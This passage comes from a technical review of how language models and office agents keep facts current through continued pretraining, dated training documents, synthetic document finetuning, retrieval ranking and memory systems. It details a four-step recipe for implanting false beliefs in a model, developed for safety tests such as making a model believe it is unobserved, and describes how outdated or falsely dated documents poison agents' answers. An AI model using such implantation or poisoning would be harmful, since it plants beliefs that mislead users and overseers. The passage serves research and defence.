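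The gains remained after supervised finetuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. Further training on preferred answers increased the gains in OLMo2-7B and reduced them slightly in Llama-3.1-8B. A developer who continues pretraining therefore has to repeat these stages and test the finished assistant.

### Why the old fact survives

Most of the news questions are about events, so they mainly test whether a model can add facts. Replacing a fact is harder. Suppose 900 training documents name Ana as head of finance and 100 newer ones name Ben. If nothing else distinguishes the documents, the model predicts them best by giving Ana a probability of 0.9. The training objective rewards matching the text and has no rule that later documents override earlier ones. Filtering out false documents wouldn't help, because the 900 were correct when written.

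New crawls also repeat old text. In the crawls Öncel and colleagues used, only 30–40% of web addresses were new, and earlier crawls had already visited the rest. The researchers think the models remembered older events so well because the repeated pages act as replay. For the office agent, this repetition means an April crawl may include a February staff page that still names Ana.

The same problem affects models trained from scratch. Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, trained models with 6 billion weights on 2.5 trillion tokens of web text. One model was trained on the crawls in date order and the other on the crawls shuffled, which is the usual practice. The model trained on shuffled text did best on older facts and worse on recent ones, even those from before its cutoff. Fabre and colleagues suggest this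 is because older facts appear more often. Longer training on shuffled text did not change the pattern.

The model trained in date order was more current than the model trained on shuffled text, and finished with similar general ability. Their training text also covered different periods, 2018 to 2025 for the ordered model and 2020 to 2024 for the shuffled one. Comparing the models only on facts up to 2024 limited the effect of this difference.

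### Dating the training documents

Dates let the model learn from both sets of documents without contradiction. In the example, the lowest average loss without dates is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or about 0.33. If every document is dated, and those from before March name Ana and the later ones name Ben, the loss can fall to zero. Training therefore pushes the model to learn when each person held the post.

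Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, express this saving as conditional mutual information, which measures how much the year Y reveals about the value V when the model already knows which fact I the question concerns:

lowest loss without the year − lowest loss with the year = MI(V; Y | I)

How much the date helps the model predict the name depends on the order of the documents. If the model trains on all of February's documents together, they all name Ana, so the date adds nothing and training does little to teach the model to use it. If the documents are shuffled, those naming Ana and those naming Ben appear close together, and only the date distinguishes them.

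Zhao and Zhu compared training on shuffled records with training in date order, using invented biographies of 25,000 people whose jobs and other details changed between 2000 and 2024. Models trained on shuffled, dated records could answer questions about any year. Models trained in date order knew the most recent records but quickly forgot earlier ones, even when every record had a date. However, they needed 27–58% fewer training steps to learn a new fact.

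To explain the faster learning, Zhao and Zhu derived a formula for the number of steps, N:

N = D / (ηA‖g₀‖₁)

Here D is the initial gap between the log-probabilities of the old and new answers, η is the learning rate, ‖g₀‖₁ is the size of the first gradient, and A is a constant fitted to the data. The gradient determines the direction and strength of the change that training makes to the model. Models trained in date order had much larger first gradients, so they closed the gap faster. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.91 with the observed number of steps, but individual predictions can be far from the observed values. For the smallest pair of models with dated records, the typical gap and gradient imply that date order should halve the number of steps, but it reduced them by only 27%.

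An office agent needs to know both past and current facts, so Zhao and Zhu trained a model on records with the older ones shuffled and the recent ones kept in order. It answered both kinds of question well and needed 16–44% fewer steps per update than a model trained on the same records fully shuffled. They also continued training Gemma-2-9B, an existing model, on a similar mixture, and its accuracy on current facts rose from 42% to 98%.

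An earlier study, *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021), found that a model pretrained on dated text could be updated in 30 times fewer steps than retraining, without losing older facts. *TiMoE* (2025) separates the periods more strictly. It trains a different part of the model, called an expert, on each period, and answers a dated question using only the experts trained on text up to that date. There is still little evidence for dating documents at full scale. Li and colleagues suggested it as future work, and Zhao and Zhu's main models had at most 682 million weights and very tidy data.

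Most questions don't mention a date, so the model needs some idea of when "now" is. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) estimates a model's "now" from the verb tenses it associates with different years. For OLMo2-1B, whose training data ended in December 2023, the estimate was January 2024. Most other estimates were also near the cutoff, although OLMo2-7B's was January 2029. A model's default "now" is usually close to the end of its training, so someone has to supply the real date.

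The date on a document also has to be right. If a developer labels the old staff page with the date of the April crawl, the model learns that Ana was still head of finance in April. The date someone wrote the page is better, but it may not be the date the fact changed.

### Writing documents for one change

The developer can avoid waiting for the web to mention Ben by generating the documents. Researchers developed synthetic document finetuning largely to give models false beliefs for safety tests, such as the belief that nobody is testing them. *Believe It or Not*, the 2025 study by Slocum and colleagues, examined how deep such beliefs go. Its recipe for each fact has four steps:

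1. Write several paragraphs describing a world in which the fact is true, with background and consequences. If gravity followed a different law, for example, the description could settle whether a year would still have the same length.
2. Have a language model list types of document, propose ideas for each type, write 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens, and revise them once.
3. Put a short marker before each document, leave the marker out of the training loss, and add 40,000 ordinary web documents. This makes the model less likely to mention the fact in unrelated answers.
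4. Finetune the model on the mixture using LoRA.

Generating the documents cost about $80 per fact with Claude Haiku 3.5 and $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano. The researchers tested 24 false facts in four classes:

| Class | Example | Conflict with the model's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. | No training text contradicts it. |
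| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022. | It contradicts reports of a recent event. |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. | It contradicts technical knowledge but sounds plausible. |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law. | It contradicts basic science. |

One study compared document finetuning with prompting and AlphaEdit on Llama 3.3 70B. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact, and the researchers used the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they split each description into single-sentence edits.

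### Measuring the depth of a belief

The study measures generality, robustness and internal representation. Generality means that the model uses the fact in tasks that don't mention it. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should account for the higher temperature when it writes code for a smart oven, discusses bakery safety or estimates a bakery's maintenance budget.

To test robustness, the researchers told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles. They also asked it to find errors in a text that stated the false claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns.

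To test how the model represented implanted facts internally, they used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They trained an ordinary probe on unrelated true and false statements, then checked whether it classified the implanted fact as true. They also trained a stricter, adversarial probe on implanted facts themselves to detect any consistent difference between the false ones and genuine knowledge.

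| Test | Prompting | AlphaEdit | Document finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the fact in related tasks | Usually, except egregious facts | Poor | Usually, except egregious facts |
| Keeps the fact when challenged | Often gives it up | Poor | Usually, except some egregious facts |
| Ordinary probe reads it as true | Usually, except egregious facts | Poor | Usually, except egregious facts |
| Adversarial probe fails to detect it | No | No | All after-cutoff facts and three of five before-cutoff facts |

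Prompting did well until someone challenged the model, so a tester who only asked questions could mistake compliance for belief. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, but it edits short associations and was poorly suited to these facts, which came with long descriptions. Making more edits per claim did not consistently help.

Beliefs from document finetuning also persisted when the model reasoned for longer. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, changed its position during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases, even when told to look for contradictions. The tests stopped at about 1,200 tokens of reasoning, which is short for a current model. Larger models believed the facts at least as much as smaller ones.

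Training failed mainly on egregious facts. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to check a text that stated it, so the law did not count as a belief under the working definition. The probability that the original model assigned to a false fact predicted the success of training fairly well, accounting for about 60% of the variation between facts on most measures (r² near 0.6).

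The model usually came to believe a fact after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Egregious facts needed more documents and more variety. For one of them, belief was 80% with 40,000 different documents but 50% with 2,000 repeated ones. Variety also helped the model use facts in indirect tasks. Training on paraphrases of a single description taught it to answer direct questions, but it used the fact less elsewhere.

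Some of the scores need careful interpretation. They exclude ambiguous answers and, for facts from after the cutoff, refusals, which made up 20% of the finetuned model's responses and 50% of the original's. The model also doesn't necessarily disbelieve a false fact that an adversarial probe detects. The probe may instead have detected words expressing surprise, which were unusually common in the generated documents.

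### Warnings, side effects and later work

The source of the information had little effect on what the model believed. Replacing the people and institutions in the documents with famous ones, invented ones or none at all made almost no difference. In another test, every document carried a notice stating that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice weakened belief only in the egregious facts, although the model could recognise the documents as false when asked.

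Document finetuning therefore has no equivalent of credibility-limited revision, in which an agent can reject doubtful news, so someone has to check the documents before training. The result also suggests that marking an old page about Ana as "outdated" may not stop the model from learning it, though Slocum and colleagues tested warnings about false documents, not old ones.

The training can also make a model bring up a fact where it doesn't belong. One model learned a false story about the approval of an ALS drug, then mentioned the drug when asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy. The marker and the ordinary web text reduced this problem but did not remove it.

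Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, report another side effect. Models finetuned on documents about one false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as made-up places and substances, while their scores on three standard exams stayed about the same. Sutradhar and Roger used models smaller than Llama 3.3 70B and a different recipe, so the damage may not be as large elsewhere. They also cite *practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, a post by Apollo Research, as evidence that the method can harm a model in ways unrelated to the fact.

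Sutradhar and Roger mainly wanted to avoid a new training run for every fact. They trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, each with its fact stated in the prompt, so that the model would learn to treat any fact in that position as its own knowledge. They counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the fact without citing the prompt. On simple questions about new facts, the rate of answers counted as belief rose from 0.09 for the original Qwen3-8B to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000.

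These beliefs were weaker than those from separate finetuning when a user pushed back. They were also weaker for events after the cutoff, because the model tended to cite the prompt as its source for those events. Further training made these citations less frequent, but it may only have taught the model not to mention its source. For an office agent, naming the source would usually be an advantage.

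### What this means for true changes

Most real changes are plausible. Ben's appointment, for example, doesn't contradict basic knowledge, so document finetuning should be able to teach it more deeply than AlphaEdit or a system prompt. The documents should cover the handover, Ana's earlier approvals, and tasks such as routing invoices, because varied documents help the model apply the fact.

The study's after-cutoff facts are an easier test than real news, though. The researchers picked surprising events that had happened and taught the model that they had not, which the original model already found believable. A real update often has to teach a model that a surprising event did happen. Such an event can seem so unlikely to an outdated model that it rejects the news, as when ChatGPT denied that US forces had captured Maduro.

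The study also leaves out contraction, in which an agent stops believing something without coming to believe the opposite. If the company learns only that its record of Ana's appointment is unreliable, the agent should become unsure who runs finance. All the documents in the study assert that something is true, and it is unclear what documents would teach a model to have no opinion. Training it on statements that nobody knows who runs finance might teach it a false belief about the company.

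The study also does not show how well the method handles many changes at once. The main experiments implanted one fact at a time. The adversarial probes used a smaller model with 20 false and 20 true facts, but did not test whether the model could reason from several of them together.

The method is also expensive. Writing documents costs $80 per changed fact, so covering the 100,000 monthly Wikidata changes that Thede and colleagues counted would cost $8 million a month. It would also produce about 2 trillion tokens, nearly as much text as Fabre and colleagues used to train a whole model. Writing fewer documents per fact would cost less, but the method still suits a short list of important changes better than a general update.

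## Retrieving current documents at question time

With retrieval augmentation, the company can tell its office agent about Ben by adding one notice to the staff directory. Five steps then determine whether the agent names Ben, and an old fact can enter at any of them.

### From index to answer

1. **Index.** The system splits its documents into passages and turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. If it last did this on 27 February, the index has no entry for Ben's notice. The program that makes the embeddings ages too. Ko, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Dense Retrievers Be Updated in Evolving Corpora?*, warn that new documents can be harder to find if they differ from the text this program learned from.
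2. **Search.** The system turns the question into one or more queries. A model that assumes it is still February may add "February" to its query and look for the wrong month's page.
3. **Rank.** The system sorts the passages by how closely they match the query. An outdated page can come first because its wording is closer to the question.
4. **Place in context.** The top few passages go into the context. Two versions of one page often arrive together, because they are nearly the same text.
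5. **Answer.** The model reads the passages and writes an answer, but it may keep to what its weights supply.

Most systems rank by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers, q for the question and d for the document:

sim(q, d) = q·d / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces this method to 1975, when a text was represented as a list of numbers reflecting how often each word occurred. Modern systems use learned embeddings but compare them in the same way. The similarity score doesn't depend on whether a document is still in force. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that if a company changes a deadline from 30 days to 60, both versions of the policy match a question about the deadline almost equally well. *TEMPS* (2026) adds that training does not teach the underlying text encoders to distinguish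 times.

### Ranking three notices about the head of finance

Suppose someone at the company's main office asks the agent on 20 April, "Who is head of finance?" The search finds three notices, and the system puts only the top one in the context. For simplicity, this example measures similarity by counting words, as the 1975 method did. Without small words such as "is" and "of", the question has two words and the February notice has three, including both of the question's. Their similarity is 2/(√2 × √3) = 0.82.

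| Notice | Date | Similarity | Similarity and time combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana is head of finance | 3 February | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| Ben succeeds Ana as finance chief | 1 March | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| Carla is head of finance in Lisbon | 15 April | 0.71 | 0.85 |

The answer depends on how the system ranks them:

- **By similarity alone**, the February notice comes first and the agent names Ana.
- **By date, newest first**, the Lisbon notice comes first and the agent names Carla, who runs finance at another office. Without that notice, this ranking would have given the right answer.
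- **By explicit supersession**, the system starts from the best match, the February notice, finds a record that Ben's notice replaces it, and gives the agent Ben's notice instead.

The last column uses a formula from Nam, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TimelyRAG*:

score = (1 − α) × similarity + α × e^(−γz)

z is 0 for a notice in force on the date the question concerns, and 1 for the candidate furthest from that date. The table uses α = 0.5 and γ = 2, and omits the formula's smaller terms for each document's filing date. Ana's February notice lapsed on 28 February, so its time score is e^(−2), or 0.14, while the other two score 1. This lowers Ana's notice in the ranking, but the Lisbon notice still ranks first because it is also in force and matches the question better than Ben's. If an auditor asked about 10 February, the same formula would favour Ana's notice, while a newest-first rule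 would get the answer wrong.

Nam and colleagues distinguish the date a document entered the store from the period it covers. Some old rules still apply to some people, such as students who enrolled before graduation requirements changed. On 12,000 generated questions about regulations in Korean, their method improved a standard measure of ranking quality by up to 28.6%. *Re3* (2025) instead trains the system to choose how to balance relevance and recency for each question.

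Dates can also mislead a language model that ranks search results. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) added invented publication dates to the top 100 results and had seven models, all now old, rerank them. The dates moved individual passages by up to 95 places. When a model chose between two equally relevant passages, giving the newer date to the one it had rejected reversed its choice in up to 25% of cases on average.

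Bacellar (2026), in *Controlling Authority Retrieval*, gives an exact account of ranking by supersession. Let A be the documents that the similarity search finds:

- cl(A) is A together with every document that supersedes something in A.
- front(S) is the set of documents in S that nothing else in S supersedes.

The system should give the model front(cl(A)). In the office example, A contains only the February notice, cl(A) adds Ben's notice, and front(cl(A)) keeps only Ben's. If A also contained the Lisbon notice, front(cl(A)) would keep it too, because nothing supersedes it, and the model would have to identify it as being about another office.

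Ranking by similarity alone can't guarantee this result. If the system keeps five passages and five others match the question better than the replacement, the replacement never reaches the model. Bacellar tested an ordinary similarity search on three real collections. A search succeeded only if its top five documents supported the right answer and included a replacement for any superseded document among them. This happened for 27% of questions about software security, 17% about overruled US Supreme Court decisions and 6% about drug approvals. Looking up later documents on the same subject raised these figures to 98%, 93% and 77%. The drug result was lowest because many questions matched more than one chain of documents, and dates alone were not enough to identify the relevant chain.

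### Memory against document

A retrieved page in the model's context may still contradict what the model learned in training. The right response depends on which of the two is out of date.

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 pieces of official guidance in medicine, law, software and platform policy that had been correct and then changed. They gave models one outdated document on questions the models had answered correctly without help. Without any instruction to trust the document, a Llama model abandoned 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model 37%. Telling them to follow it raised these rates to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after seeing a single outdated document. Four open models followed current documents in 97–100% of trials, so the difficulty is in telling which documents still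 apply.

The researchers then gave the models the same old document twice for each of 50 changes in guidance, changing only the date on which they had to answer. One date fell while the document was valid and the other after it had lapsed. With dates alone, the models' answers changed little. When the prompt stated when the guidance stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 47 or 50 depending on the format. Smaller models improved less. The company should therefore write both the publication date and "in force until 28 February" on Ana's notice.

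Instructions also affect how a model treats false pages. Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, asked models 1,827 questions about events before their cutoffs and 1,802 about later ones, with a true, a false or an uninformative passage. One prompt told the model to give the answer it believed correct if the passage contradicted its knowledge. Another asked it to check whether the passage was reliable and sufficient, then answer from it or decline. The table shows percentages for three of the five models tested on the earlier events:

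| Model | Adopts the false answer: own knowledge first | Adopts the false answer: check, then use the passage | Right with a true passage: own knowledge first | Right with a true passage: check, then use the passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.9 | 87.0 | 85.8 | 64.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7 | 74.8 | 92.3 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9 | 86.8 | 77.4 | 55.9 |

Asking the models to check the passage made both results worse. A false passage can be fluent and consistent enough to pass the check, and when the passage was true, the models often declined to answer. Lai and Huang also tried giving the passage priority without a check. On 902 recent questions, this produced the most false answers in all five models, so the priority rule seems to do more harm than the check.

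A prompt that warned of misleading passages and told the model to prioritize its own knowledge recovered between 82.5% and 98.9% of the correct answers that the checking prompt had lost. This prompt is risky for the office agent because its belief about Ana is stale, whereas the models' knowledge was often correct on the questions tested. A prompt that favors the agent's memory would also favor that stale belief.

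Several features of the fact and the passage also matter:

- **Plausibility.** The less plausible a passage is, the more a model keeps to its memory, according to *Task Matters* (2025). *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) uses the quality of the evidence to reconcile two earlier studies. In one, models kept their remembered answer 47% of the time when researchers merely swapped a name in the text. In the other, they followed fluent passages written to support the new claim 96% of the time.
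- **Model size and how common the fact is.** In tests of 31 models with up to 32 billion weights, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, found that larger models relied more on memory. Most models also did so for countries that people write about often, but the largest one tested did not.
- **How often the fact changes.** Context persuades models least about facts that change or that people dispute, as *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports. This is awkward, because changing facts are the main reason to use retrieval.

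Earlier changes to the weights matter too, since Anand found that 1,000 edits made a model worse at judging which documents to believe.

### Document against document

When two retrieved pages disagree, the model has to choose between them or explain the difference. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, gave models fixed sets of pages for 144 questions about fast-changing facts. The right pages were always present. GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy depended on what came with them:

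| Other pages in the context | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.8% |
| Outdated pages | 64.6% |
| Outdated pages and pages that answer a slightly different question | 55.6% |
| The same, plus old pages with new dates and invented claims | 43.1% |
| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% |

Outdated pages alone did little harm, because the model could pick the newest one. The second kind of page resembles the Lisbon notice, and it was often newer than the correct page. Having the model judge each page before answering raised the last two figures to 57.6% and 43.1%, but the same step lowered the scores of GLM-4.7-Flash, a weaker model.

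Hu and colleagues also changed pages' dates and web addresses while leaving their text alone. Scores fell by 7.3 points when they swapped dates between correct and outdated pages, and by 23.6 points when they swapped web addresses between correct and deceptive pages. Ahmed and colleagues found that dates had little effect, but their models saw only one document and had to work out whether it still applied, whereas a model with several documents only has to compare their dates.

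Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, isolated the effect of the source on a model's answer. They showed 13 open models two tables about the same fictional person or thing, which differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and asked which value was right. They measured how much naming the sources changed the probability of an answer. If a model gives answer A a probability of 0.5 without sources, and 0.7 when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user, the preference for the agency is 0.2. The models generally preferred government sources to newspapers, and preferred both to private individuals and social media users.

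Repetition could reverse this preference. When a social media user's table appeared twice, the models preferred it to the government's, although the second copy added no evidence. Naming two users above a single table had much less effect, so the models responded more to repeated text than to the number of sources. An index with three copies of Ana's notice and one of Ben's could therefore lead the agent to prefer Ana's. Removing duplicates would help, as would recording which notice each copy came from.

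The effect of document order varies. Schuster and colleagues ran every pair in both orders because models can favour one position. In Hu and colleagues' test with outdated pages, changing the correct page's position in the context made no significant difference for GPT-5.4-mini.

A page can also conflict with a database. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) combined text with entries from a knowledge graph, which is a database of facts and the links between them. Conflicting evidence lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 86 to 22 in one setting and to 76 in another.

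### Question against document

A question can contain an outdated belief. Someone who asks "Why hasn't Ana approved invoice 17 yet?" assumes that Ana still approves large invoices. A good answer would correct this and explain that the invoice is now with Ben, but that is harder because the question names Ana, which makes the search favour pages about her.

In Bacellar's example from software security, an engineer asks whether a flaw in lodash, a widely used programming library, is "still unpatched". The original warning matches almost every word of the question. The note announcing the repair uses different words, such as "release" and "fixed", and ranks 420th among 2,300 documents. GPT-4o-mini, an old, small model, wrongly answered "not patched" for 39% of questions where a patch existed. Looking up later documents about the same flaw cut this to 16%.

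In many cases the search never found the right page, so these figures do not show how often a model reads that page and still accepts a false assumption. Fouilhé and colleagues tested the effect of wording alone by keeping the contradicting statement the same and rephrasing the question, for example by starting it with "Of course". Rephrasing changed how often a model relied on its memory by up to 95 percentage points.

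### Retrieval as belief revision

Retrieval satisfies AGM's success postulate once the system finds the new page and the model follows it. The page can also include its source, the date of the change and the reason for it, details that Hase and colleagues found missing from edit requests. Ana's notice can stay in the store as a fact about February, as KM update requires when the world changes.

Deleting a page also takes effect immediately. If the announcement about Ben was a hoax, the company deletes it and its supersession record, and the February notice applies again, much as Doyle's system restored Ana when the news about Ben lost its justification. The weights still encode beliefs from training, so deletion is not full contraction. If the company deletes all its records about the post as unreliable, the agent will probably go back to naming Ana. The company would do better to add a notice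 saying that the holder is unknown.

The other postulates are harder to meet. Extensionality fails if a rewording changes which pages the system finds, or if a second copy of a notice changes which one the model believes. Consistency fails if the system retrieves Ben's notice for one question and Ana's for the next.

Retrieval also changes an answer only if the search finds the page with the update, so a change may not reach every answer that depends on it. A search for "Who approves invoice 17?" may return the invoice and the approval rule but not the notice about Ben, in which case the model supplies Ana's name from its weights. A model can avoid this by reading the rule and then searching for the current head of finance. Even finding the right page may not be enough. In *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026), the search always ranked the correct update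 first, but accuracy on two-step questions was still at least 64 points lower than when the model read the whole current text. The model was Llama-3.1-8B, which is small and may reason poorly.

### Long contexts and search tools

That gap is a reason to skip the ranking step. A context of a million tokens could hold all the company's staff notices, so it would include both Ben's notice and the approval rule. For facts outside the company, the model can search the web, read what it finds and search again. Search improved the overall accuracy of all 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested on real questions, raising GPT-5.4's from 48.6% to 70.1%.

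But 70.1% was also the best result. To find out why models still failed, Hu and colleagues checked whether the search had found the necessary evidence, then ran the model again with only the right pages. If it succeeded, they put the other pages back. If it then failed again, the other pages had distracted it. The two best systems, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed more often after finding the evidence than because they hadn't found it, and distraction was the main cause.

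The test probably overstates how often search fails, because the largest group of questions came from a set that experts had refined until leading models got them wrong. Newer models may also do better. Some answers in the key had gone out of date, and the researchers excluded those cases. But models with search also make errors on ordinary questions. Every model in the June audit of election answers could search the web, and some answers were still outdated.

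A longer context removes the risk of missing Ben's notice, but it also brings in Ana's notice, its copies and the Lisbon notice. The model that did well by reading everything was given a text that was already current. The company can produce such a text by removing superseded notices or marking when they lapsed, but its staff or software must then determine which notices still hold before the model reads them.

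## How stale and contradictory beliefs show in an agent's actions

Even with Ben's notice in its context, the office agent may still send invoice 17 to Ana. An operator sees only what the agent does and what its log records, so it helps to sort the failures by how they look from outside:

| What the observer sees | In the office |
|---|---|
| Acting on a superseded fact | The agent sends invoice 17 to Ana. |
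| Accepting a false premise in a request | A colleague asks for a reminder to Ana to approve invoice 17, and the agent writes one. |
| Stating the new fact but acting on the old one | The agent names Ben as head of finance, then puts Ana's name on the approval form. |
| Inconsistent actions within one task | In a single batch, the agent sends invoice 17 to Ben and another large invoice to Ana. |
| Acting on an observation that was true some steps ago | The agent reads the account balance, makes three payments, then approves a fourth using the balance it read at the start. |

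*Operative Contexts* distinguishes what an agent has stored from its operative context, the information that guides its behaviour. An agent can have Ben's name stored but act on Ana's, and the user may see no sign of the mismatch.

Most of the measured evidence concerns the first three rows. The four studies of agent memory below give models a fixed text to read, so they provide no rates for the last two rows.

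### Memories that nobody corrects

People rarely tell an assistant that something it remembers is out of date. A user who once said they cycle to work may later ask how to recover from a broken leg without mentioning the bicycle. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, call this an implicit conflict: a later message makes an earlier belief invalid, but no message says so. They distinguish two types:

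- In a **direct conflict**, both messages concern the same thing. A user says they live in Seattle, then mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland.
- In a **propagated conflict**, news about one thing undermines a belief about another, as the broken leg does for the cycling.

The researchers built 400 scenarios, split evenly between the two types, covering more than 100 everyday topics. A language model wrote the conflicting messages, a second model rejected pairs that were implausible or too obvious, and human experts reviewed and edited the remaining pairs. The researchers then turned each message into a conversation and placed it among unrelated conversations in histories of up to 150,000 tokens.

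Each scenario has three questions, which the model answers separately:

| Probe | Example | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the change | Does the user still cycle to work? | Says that the broken leg rules this out |
| Resisting a false premise | The user cycles every day, so write a maintenance plan for the bike. | Corrects the premise |
| Acting on the change | Suggest a commute for this week. | Plans a journey without the bicycle |

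The table gives the percentage of good answers for some of the systems. In each pair, the first figure is for direct conflicts and the second is for propagated ones. LightMem and CUPMem are memory systems that run on GPT-4o-mini.

| System | Recognises | Resists | Acts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 / 69.0 | 30.0 / 14.0 | 71.0 / 55.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 / 42.0 | 4.0 / 3.5 | 39.0 / 23.0 | 31.3 |
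| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 / 9.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 29.0 / 17.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0 / 9.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 11.0 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1.0 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMem | 91.0 / 89.0 | 78.0 / 75.0 | 32.0 / 43.0 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best among the models without a memory system. On direct conflicts, it recognised 92% of the outdated beliefs but resisted only 30% of the requests that assumed they were still true. Some of that gap may come from the wording, because asking whether the user "still" cycles hints at a change. The premise of a request is also some evidence, since someone who asks for a bike maintenance plan may have recovered. Accepting the premise is therefore not always unreasonable, though it would be better to check.

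Some of the expected conclusions are debatable too. In one of the paper's examples, a user who had settled in Portland finds a bark scorpion in their boot. The model is expected to infer that the user no longer lives there, though they might be on a trip. The automatic judge agreed with human markers 95.8% of the time, which shows that the marking was consistent but doesn't establish that every expected conclusion is the only sensible one.

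LightMem often answered incorrectly even when its search found the new evidence. The search returned that evidence for 77.5% of the recognition and premise questions, but in those cases the final answer was still wrong for 56.1% of recognition questions and 99.0% of premise questions. For practical requests, 78.6% of answers failed despite the new evidence. Much of the problem arose when LightMem stored the new message. The old memory was among the three closest matches 60.5% of the time, but the system classified only 3.3% of those old memories as needing changes. Both versions then stayed in the store, with no indication of which was current.

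CUPMem, the researchers' prototype, makes that decision when a conversation arrives:

1. It extracts possible changes, such as a move to another city.
2. It collects the old memories that each change touches directly, and others that the change might affect, such as a commute.
3. A language model decides whether each old memory still holds, is stale, has a replacement or is now uncertain.
4. When a question arrives, the system presents only the active memories as current and blocks premises that rest on stale ones.

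This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. The option to mark a memory as uncertain also gives the system a form of contraction. But CUPMem acted correctly on only 32% of direct conflicts and 43% of propagated ones, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro. CUPMem's overall lead comes from recognising changes and rejecting outdated premises. The model also has to work out each time which memories a change affects, whereas some other systems record those dependencies.

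### Assumptions the answer never states

Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, ran the same 400 scenarios with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, which scored 39.5% overall. This score doesn't show that Sonnet 5 is worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro, because Sonnet 5 read short excerpts chosen by a search instead of the full history, and the search found both the old and the new evidence only 58% of the time.

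On direct conflicts, Sonnet 5 still resisted only 21.5% of false premises. But it acted correctly in 63.5% of cases and recognised the change in 61.5%, so a model's practical answers do not always lag behind its explicit ones.

Sun and He explain that the practical failures are hard to catch because an answer can depend on an outdated belief without stating it. For example, a user who has moved from Seattle to Austin and asks for weekend ideas may get a plan full of Seattle outings that never says the user lives in Seattle. When GPT-5.5 checked draft answers for outdated assumptions, it caught 88% of those in answers to recognition questions and all of those in answers to questions with a false premise, but only 38% of those in answers to practical requests. Asking it to reason step by step, or showing it examples, lowered the rate for practical requests to as little as 13%.

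Their remedy starts from the memory instead of the draft. A model lists changes in the user's situation and supports each with one old and one new quotation. A program checks that the quotations exist and that the new one came later. The system then tests the draft against each current value and rewrites it if necessary.

This raised the score to 73.6%. A control with the same evidence and number of model calls, but no list of changes, scored 69.2%, so most of the improvement came from checking and rewriting the draft rather than from the list. The full method also rewrote 80% of answers when nothing had changed, mostly by adding unnecessary questions to the user. A version that made only repairs rewrote 3% of those answers and still scored 72.3%. The method did not improve accuracy on a harder set of 120 scenarios.

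### Old records that look current

An outdated note does more harm when it looks recent. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) studied this in four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. They wrote 300 scenarios in which the model chooses one of three actions, and measured reliance, the probability that the model acts on the outdated value.

In half the scenarios, a stored note was the only information available. When that note was outdated, the models followed it 92% to 100% of the time, which was reasonable because they had no newer information.

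The other half put a current, authoritative value in the prompt as well. For example, a calendar places a meeting in Room B and an old note places it in Room A. The next table shows reliance on a plain old note and on the most misleading version, which looked newer than the calendar entry:

| Model size | Plain old note | Most misleading note |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 19% | 63% |
| 1.7 billion | 0% | 72% |
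| 4 billion | 0% | 93% |
| 8 billion | 0% | 100% |

To separate the causes, Hu and Ramachandran varied the note's label, date, source and position in all 16 combinations. Giving the old note a date later than the calendar's raised reliance on it by 56 percentage points in the largest model and 26 in the smallest. Removing the label that identified it as a note added 32 and 23 points, respectively, while an official-sounding source added only 14 and 13. The later date had an effect even when it was only one day ahead of the calendar.

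The larger models read the dates correctly, so their mistake was trusting a false date, although preferring the newer record is usually sensible. An office program that copies Ana's old note in March and stamps it with that day's date could therefore mislead a capable agent more than a weak one.

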